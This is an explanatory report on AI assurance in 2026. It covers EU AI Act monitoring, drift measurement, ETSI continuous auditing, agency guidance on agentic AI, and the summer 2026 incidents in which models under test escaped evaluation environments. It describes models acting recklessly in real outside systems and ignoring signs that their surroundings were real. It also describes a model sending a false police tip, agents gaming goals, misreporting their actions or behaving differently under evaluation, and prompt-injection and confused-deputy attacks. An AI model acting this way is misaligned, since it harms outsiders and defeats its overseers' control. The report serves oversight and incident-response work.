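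The Commission was going to issue a binding template for providers' post-release monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. Providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but two banks may measure such different things that a supervisor cannot compare their results.

### The missing standards

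The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity, so providers have to guess how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, such as test methods and limits, and meeting them brings a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on risk management, prEN 18228, and one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282.

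In July 2026 the European Union still described the standards as delayed, and the Omnibus set no delivery date for either of these two. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have supporting measures in place "in due time". ETSI's EN 304 223 addresses similar security topics, but a company cannot rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

A high-risk system can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. This applies only to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements. The provision helps companies that sell software or connected devices but does little for a bank that builds a model for its own use.

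### Criticism from Germany's accreditation body

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Mattis Jacobs and three colleagues, maps the assessment procedures in each product law to the products that law covers. All four work for the German body that accredits conformity assessors, but wrote the paper in their own name.

They object first to how the Act classifies products as high-risk. The classification depends on whether the law covering the product requires an outside assessor, and legislators usually decided that with the product without AI in mind. Adding AI can therefore make a product more dangerous without changing its classification. For example, custom-made medical software may inform a decision that could kill a patient, yet the medical devices law requires outside assessment of custom-made devices only when they are implants of the highest risk class. AI in that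 software would not be high-risk by this route. According to the Act's preamble, sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. Jacobs and colleagues point out that some do. The EU's machinery law, for instance, requires an outside assessor for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning.

Their second objection is that many product procedures don't require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. An assessor might thoroughly examine the design of a lift's AI component without checking whether the manufacturer would notice if the component began to fail. The researchers finished their paper in March 2026, before the Omnibus addressed much of this objection. Assessors of products that remain under the AI Act's procedure must now examine quality management too, and the Act's rules on later surveillance apply. The change is more than the technical correction the EU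 calls it, because quality management includes monitoring after release.

The assessors' qualifications also vary. For most procedures, the preferred accreditation standard is the one for certifying products. For some it is the standard for auditing management systems, with extra product knowledge required, and for three it is the standard for inspection bodies. Two AI components with the same legal requirements could therefore go to assessors with quite different expertise. Jacobs and his co-authors have a professional interest in uniform accreditation, but anyone can check their mapping against the laws.

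### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Even a strict assessment before release cannot find every failure. Suppose the bank puts 3,000 questions to its assistant, drawn at random from those customers ask, and every answer is right. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

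A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures in a million uses. If no test fails, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so the bank would need about three million tests without a failure to lower it to one in a million. Few organisations could write and mark that many, but a busy assistant may answer three million questions within a year or two.

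The limit also depends on how the bank ran the test. If the 3,000 questions were 100 questions in 30 wordings each, they might provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would put the limit near 3 per cent. If the people marking the answers missed half the failures, the limit would double to 0.2 per cent.

After release, customers may start asking about things that were not in the test, such as a new type of account, and the calculation would then no longer apply. It never applied to attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random. A phrase that appears in one question in a billion would almost certainly be missing from the test, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

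Testing before release is still necessary, because monitoring detects a failure only after a customer has encountered it. A few hundred tests are enough to expose a fault that affects one answer in 50, and the bank should fix such a fault before launch. Monitoring is for failures that are too rare to show up in those tests or that first appear after release.

### Measuring drift

For a model that works on numbers or categories, a common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides the inputs into bands, compares each band's share today with its share in the training data, and adds up the results:

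PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50 per cent of the loans in the bank's training data were small, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent large, but 35 per cent of this month's applications are for large loans.

| Loan size | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
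| Small | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |
| Total | | | | | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. The shares of large and small loans both moved by 15 points, but the large loans contribute more to the index because their share started at 20 per cent, which makes the change proportionally larger. Under the rule of thumb that ETSI quotes, a value below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift and anything above 0.25 is major drift, so 0.14 is a reason to investigate.

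The index does not show that the model has become less accurate. If the model predicts repayment equally well for large and small loans, the shift does not make its predictions worse. The predictions can also get worse while the index stays at zero, for example if interest rates rise and the same kinds of applicants begin to default more often. The index also does not show the direction of a shift, so a move from 35/30/35 back to 50/30/20 would also give 0.14.

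The choice of bands affects the result. If the bank had counted medium and large loans as one band, the shares would have gone from 50/50 to 35/65 and the index would have been 0.09, which counts as stable. Small samples also make the index unreliable. With only 20 applications in a week, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time, and an empty band makes the formula unusable because zero has no logarithm. The bank should fix its bands in advance, wait for enough applications and compare the predictions with actual repayments as soon as it can.

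### Why language models are harder to monitor

The bank's assistant receives text, which is not already divided into bands. The bank could sort the questions by topic, length or language and calculate an index for each. These indexes would show a surge in mortgage questions but not whether the answers were right, and a single hostile letter would barely change them.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), points out that a model can also behave differently when given the same input twice. If the bank asks a fixed set of questions every week, one changed answer proves little. It has to ask each question several times and compare the proportion of wrong answers from week to week. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so the results may be too favourable if the questions are recognisable as a test.

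Then somebody has to decide which answers are wrong. For loans, the bank finds out only when the customer repays or defaults, and it never finds out about applicants it turned away. For the assistant, nobody may know whether an answer was right unless an employee looks it up. Employees cannot read a million conversations. A second language model could mark them all, but it also makes mistakes, so people still need to check a sample of its marks.

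Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind | Question | A check for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Mark a sample of answers every week |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | Record response times and breakdowns |
| Human factors | Are the answers clear and useful to people? | Count customers who telephone after using the chat |
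| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Search the logs for attempted prompt injection |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Check that the data notice is still accurate |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | See whether some groups of customers get worse advice |

Participants wanted practical standards for all of this and found few. Some did not know what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Logs were hard to combine when a system's components ran separately. One participant said that customers ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a bank that relied on these surveys would hear mostly complaints. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because the conversations that reveal a fault may contain customers' personal details.

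Participants also saw little commercial reason for companies to report incidents, since a report may help the whole industry but embarrasses the company that files it. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and it places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The bank has neither duty for its assistant.

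The NIST report collects problems and opinions but does not test any monitoring method. Its most useful result for an assessor may be its list of unsettled questions, including who should do the monitoring and how often. A provider whose plan firmly answers both of these questions is ahead of much of the field.

### From requirement to automated verdict

ETSI's specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008, was published in January 2026 and applies to AI systems of any kind. It replaces the occasional audit with software that measures a system again and again and updates its status. The AI Act does not demand this method; ETSI offers it as one way to meet the Act's requirements. The steps are:

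1. The organisation collects the laws, standards and policies that apply to the system. If two of them conflict, law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.
2. It picks the qualities at stake, such as privacy or accuracy, and lists the risks to each.
3. It turns each risk into a requirement that it can measure, and decides how often to check it.
4. It chooses a metric and a threshold for each requirement, and gives reasons for the threshold.
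5. It sets up a tool to take the measurement automatically and decides how long to keep the evidence.
6. Interested parties review this plan at the start, and again after any significant change.
7. The software takes the measurements on schedule, and also after events such as a new model version or a security alarm.
8. It compares the results with the thresholds, and the organisation confirms, adjusts or withdraws the system's conformity status.

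One of ETSI's two worked examples is a fictional assistant that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies, so it resembles the bank's.

| Element | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Sources | Article 15 of the AI Act; the EU's data protection law |
| Qualities | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs; check weekly and after each release |
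| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which the tool detects personal data; at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A language tool that finds names, and a pattern search for details such as email addresses |
| Result | 0.3% |
| Verdict | Conformant |

The requirement allows no personal data, but the metric allows it in one entry out of 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero would be impractical because the tool raises false alarms. This is reasonable, but the metric doesn't distinguish false alarms from real leaks. In 100,000 entries, 0.3 per cent is 300 detections, and the verdict would be "conformant" even if all of them were real leaks. The tool may also miss some leaks. Someone at the bank should read the 300 entries before accepting the verdict.

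The second example is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. Its population stability index reaches 0.27 and stays above the threshold of 0.20 for three days, so the report marks the system as temporarily non-conformant and gives a retraining date eight days later. An annual audit might have found the same problem months later, after the shop had ordered the wrong stock.

The provider can use these results for its own assessment or give an outside body access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certifier's software could renew or revoke as new data arrives. The provider is responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for the decision. A supplier can publish its status in the same machine-readable form, so the bank's system could check every day whether its model still conforms, although the bank would still be relying on thresholds that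 its supplier chose.

### Do unmeasurable requirements drop out?

Critics can object that automated auditing checks only what software can measure, and ETSI's text supports this objection. Under that text, an organisation should include a source in the process only if it can derive metrics from the source and audit it continuously. It is hard to set a threshold for whether a loan applicant received an explanation she could understand, or whether the bank should be using AI for the decision at all. The assessment also excludes any risk the organisation has accepted, so a bank could accept the risk of indirect prompt injection, measure everything else and receive a clean report every week.

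The workshop participants in the NIST study had a similar worry. They cited the streetlight effect, in which people search where data is easy to get, and Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if managers reward staff for a low rate of detected personal data, the easiest way to succeed is to make the detector less sensitive.

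ETSI's method is partly defensible because writing down a metric requires deciding what the requirement means, which would rule out many vague promises. Each result must also be traceable to its threshold, risk and legal source, so a reviewer can dispute a particular choice. Manual assessment has gaps too, since an auditor who visits once a year does not observe the system between visits.

This defence works only for requirements in the plan. The organisation under audit writes the plan, and a reviewer cannot trace what it left out. In self-assessment, the organisation also judges the results. The bank could fix much of this by attaching two lists to every automated report, one of the legal requirements that have no metric and one of the risks it has accepted, each with a named person who reviews it by hand. An outside assessor should read those lists before the scores.

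## Guidance for AI agents and for the testing stage itself, 2026

Most assessment methods from 2019 to 2025 judge what a system produces, such as an answer, a forecast or a credit score. An AI agent also acts, using tools over several steps, so a mistake or an attack can change a record or move money before anyone reads the output. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies published guidance for organisations that use agents. That summer, agents under test got into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. In October, three American agencies published a second document about incidents during training and testing.

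### What changes when a model can act

Suppose the bank gives its customer assistant three tools, to change an address, refund a fee and order a replacement card. The model file and its hash are unchanged, and the model would score the same in a test of its answers. But a hostile letter that previously could make the assistant quote someone else's correspondence could now make it send a thief a working card.

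That attack needs two tools, because changing an address does little harm alone and a replacement card normally goes to the customer. ETSI's standard requires a risk assessment of each permission, but assessors also need to check what an agent's permissions allow in combination. Three tools make three pairs and ten make 45, not counting longer sequences.

Ordinary errors also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82 per cent of the time.

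An agent's behaviour depends on its deployment as much as on its model. A supplier's test report covers the model with the supplier's tools and instructions. If a bank then adds a refund tool, it is running an untested system, even though the model has not changed. An assessor should record the tools, permissions and instructions alongside the model's version number, and treat a new tool as a reason to test again.

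### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It mainly covers agents built on language models. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity work, because an agent is still software that runs on computers and communicates over networks. They group the risks into five types and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

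Privilege risks come first because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater ones. The actions appear in the logs as those of an authorised agent, which delays detection. Stealing an agent's secret key has a similar effect, especially if several agents share one key.

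Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up a system. For example, a support agent might include another company's scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly, and check permissions only at start-up. If an attacker takes over the component, the start-up approval still applies, so the agent can use account functions that should require a new check for each request. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

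Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's running time might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, in which a system meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may misreport their own actions or behave differently during evaluation. In the main example, a dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority over those logs.

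Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small coordination fault can make several agents pass an unclear task back and forth until they exhaust the available computing power. One of them may then invent an answer that the next accepts as fact. Models also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's.

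Accountability risks affect the investigation after an error. If a planning agent, a retrieval agent and a payment agent together approve a wrong payment, it may be hard to tell which of them caused the error. The logs are long, repetitive and scattered, and repeating the request may not reproduce the error.

The five kinds of problem overlap. For instance, the dishonest employee exploits a confused deputy, which the agencies discuss under privilege. An assessor can use the five headings to look for problems, but counting the problems under each would mean little.

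### Measures at each stage

The agencies recommend well over a hundred practices. The table gives a selection, with an application to the bank's assistant.

| Stage | Main readers | Selected measures | For the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and keys; set limits on what it may plan; include points where people can interrupt it | The refund tool accepts requests only from the assistant's own key |
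| Development | Developers and vendors | Test with different tools and degrees of autonomy; use only approved tools; keep a version to return to | Repeat the hostile-letter tests with each combination of tools |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Write a threat model; extend autonomy in steps; make the agent stop and ask a person when a case is uncertain | The assistant drafts refunds and employees issue them |
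| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor tool calls and internal steps as well as outputs; check permissions at every request; require human approval for high-impact actions | An employee approves each change of address |

Developers, vendors and operators each have their own sections, as in ETSI's division of responsibilities, but buyers should also read the design and development sections when choosing an agent. The bank could turn those sections into questions for its supplier.

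The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when the agent must ask for human approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, a check that would have stopped the dishonest employee.

Having employees approve every action is impractical. If the bank's assistant took 10,000 actions a day and an employee spent 30 seconds on each, the checks would take about 83 hours a day. The agencies therefore tell organisations to classify actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. For example, the bank can reclaim a small fee refunded by mistake, but it may not recover a card sent to the wrong address.

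The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. One persuasive letter could mislead every agent that uses the same model, so the bank would do better to have ordinary software apply a fixed rule, such as issuing no new card within a week of a change of address.

Like the 2023 guidelines, the guidance has no separate section on retirement. The omission matters more for agents, because a retired agent may leave behind keys that still give access to other systems. The closest measure is a register of approved agents, which the organisation regularly compares with the agents that are running. The bank should add a step to its shutdown plan for cancelling every key the assistant held.

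### Beginning with low-risk tasks

The agencies' general advice is stricter than their list of measures. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should first consider whether they need an agent, since dropping an unnecessary procedure may be safer than automating it. If they go ahead, they should start with a clearly defined task, widen the agent's access as evaluations justify it, and narrow it after failures.

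Read literally, the low-risk limit rules out the bank's new assistant, because customers' addresses are sensitive. But the agencies also explain how to control high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to exceed the limit. A sensible assessor would treat it as the default and ask any organisation that exceeds it for written reasons and stronger controls.

Caution with AI agents is justified partly because they are hard to test. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies describe reliable validation of an agent's security as nearly impossible where such gaps exist. An organisation that cannot measure a risk well has good reason to limit the damage in advance. Doing so means giving up some useful automation,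 which the agencies openly accept by putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure led the company to search its own test records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, names Google and Meta among the other companies with such incidents. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

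Anthropic found a fourth case in August and published its conclusions about all four in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces them to cybersecurity evaluations that a single outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They were running without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products, which is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do.

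Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intends. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, had also blamed the company's operational security. The company would need to fix the configuration to close the connection, and also retrain the models so that they don't behave this way at the next mistake.

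Anthropic was assessing its own conduct, but it did disclose that its first review, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident, from January. Staff found that incident while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and it found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Some automation was unavoidable, since a person reading one of those transcripts a minute would need about 77 working years. But the reviewer came from the same family of models as those under investigation and might share their blind spots. The company could test for this by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

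The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### Evaluation as a stage that needs securing

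Earlier guidance mostly treats evaluation as a safeguard for customers, but the incidents showed that the test itself can harm outsiders. A test of dangerous abilities combines a new model that nobody knows well, a hostile task and reduced safeguards, all of which a careful operator would avoid in daily use. It therefore needs its own threat model, covering who outside the organisation could be harmed and who would notice.

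Realism and safety conflict in these tests. AISI had allowed internet access so that its agents would have the tools of a real attacker, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. If models behave differently under evaluation, as the May guidance warns, telling a model that it is in a simulation may also make the result a poor predictor of its behaviour in use. And if the environment turns out to be real, the model has been given a reason to ignore evidence that it is real.

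Companies that build tests are also part of the supply chain. All four of Anthropic's cases involved one partner's environment. If the bank hires specialists to attack its assistant, it should examine them as carefully as it examines the model's supplier, and ask which real systems the test could reach.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it commits to tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, with more security improvements to come. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to help the industry agree on practices that could later inform formal standards, but does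 not seek to impose them.

### Ten practices in five stages

The American response, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), appeared on 16 October. NIST wrote it with the NSA and CISA, and the title uses "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Its ten voluntary practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

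| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Reduce and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
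| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

These are the stages of an incident, and they can recur at any point in a system's life. They build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, with "prepare" covering the framework's govern, identify and protect functions. Reporting becomes a separate stage with three practices, perhaps because the summer's disclosures had been so uneven.

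The document's main contribution may be its definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and they may define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside. A "near-miss" stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

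If an attacker's letter instructs the bank's assistant to order a card for a thief and the assistant complies, the bank has a cybersecurity incident. If the assistant starts refunding fees against the bank's policy to please customers, with no attacker involved, the bank has a control incident. The distinction helps investigators because the first case calls for better defences against prompt injection and the second for changes to the agent or its limits. But it can be hard to apply early on, when nobody yet knows whether the agent read a malicious instruction. The bank should start the same emergency response in both cases and classify the event later.

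The press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the practices do. It limits them to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, so a company could leave out an incident that it stopped inside its own network, which the practices include. NIST and its partners ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work, so companies' counts of "serious" incidents will be hard to compare for now.

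Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says the later stages require tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root cause analysis and an after-action report. Johnson adds that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. These executives are able to delay a launch, but they also face the most pressure to keep it on schedule.

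NIST and its partners advise companies to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Critics quoted by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. The incidents give reason to use both, because a security firm is well placed to find an open connection, but judging why a model ignored signs that its surroundings were real takes experience with models.

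### What the affected outsiders get

The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The NIST document does ask organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to coordinate with those affected. But every practice is addressed to the organisation that runs the agent. Because all of them are voluntary, a hospital or shop whose systems an agent entered gains no right to prompt notice, to the evidence or to compensation.

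Incidents that year support the complaint. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, waited a month, and then told the government through a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta add that most of the reported cases exposed no personal data.

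Existing law does little for outsiders. The main American computer crime statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to apply when a model acted by itself. California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will require them within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but no escape so far has clearly met their narrow definitions. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules also do not require an independent investigation.

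Shorter deadlines would solve only part of this. In another case that Hoefer describes, a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts at discovery would have saved only days, because most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip. Such a deadline may also favour companies that monitor their tests badly, since they find less to report. Outsiders would gain more if companies also had to publish how long each incident went unnoticed.

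Hoefer notes that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal protection for such reports would encourage candour but could leave a victim without evidence. One compromise would be to protect reports of near-misses, in which nobody was harmed, and keep full liability for incidents that affected outsiders.

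Responsibility is also unsettled within the supply chain. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of duties between model developers, deployers and users as future work. If the bank's assistant damaged another company's system, that company might not know whether to call the bank or the model's supplier. The bank can divide these duties in its contract with the supplier and publish a contact address.

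### Reviews between stages and assessors inside companies

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The first review fills a gap in most lifecycle schemes, which treat the risk to outsiders as beginning at deployment. A model that only employees use may already have tools, passwords and a network connection. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, at a stage that comes before both reviews.

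OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Like Fraunhofer's assessments, they let a reviewer dispute a particular step, but the company still judges its own argument.

Outside assessors can reduce that weakness if they see the evidence and can publish their opinion of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described such arrangements in autumn 2026.

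| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation broad access, while its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, so one may notice what another misses, but the agreed scope can exclude the part of the company where a problem lies. METR works with both companies, which helps it compare them but adds to the critics' worry about relying on so few assessors.

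The limits on publication are defensible in principle because a report might otherwise reveal trade secrets, or a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it. Their effect in practice depends largely on who decides what counts as narrow or confidential. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after release cannot influence the decision to release. Readers could judge the reports better if each one stated how many passages the company had removed and how long it had asked the assessors to wait.

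Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner works for a public supervisor that can order changes and impose penalties, while METR has access by agreement with the company it reviews, and its main sanction is an unfavourable report.
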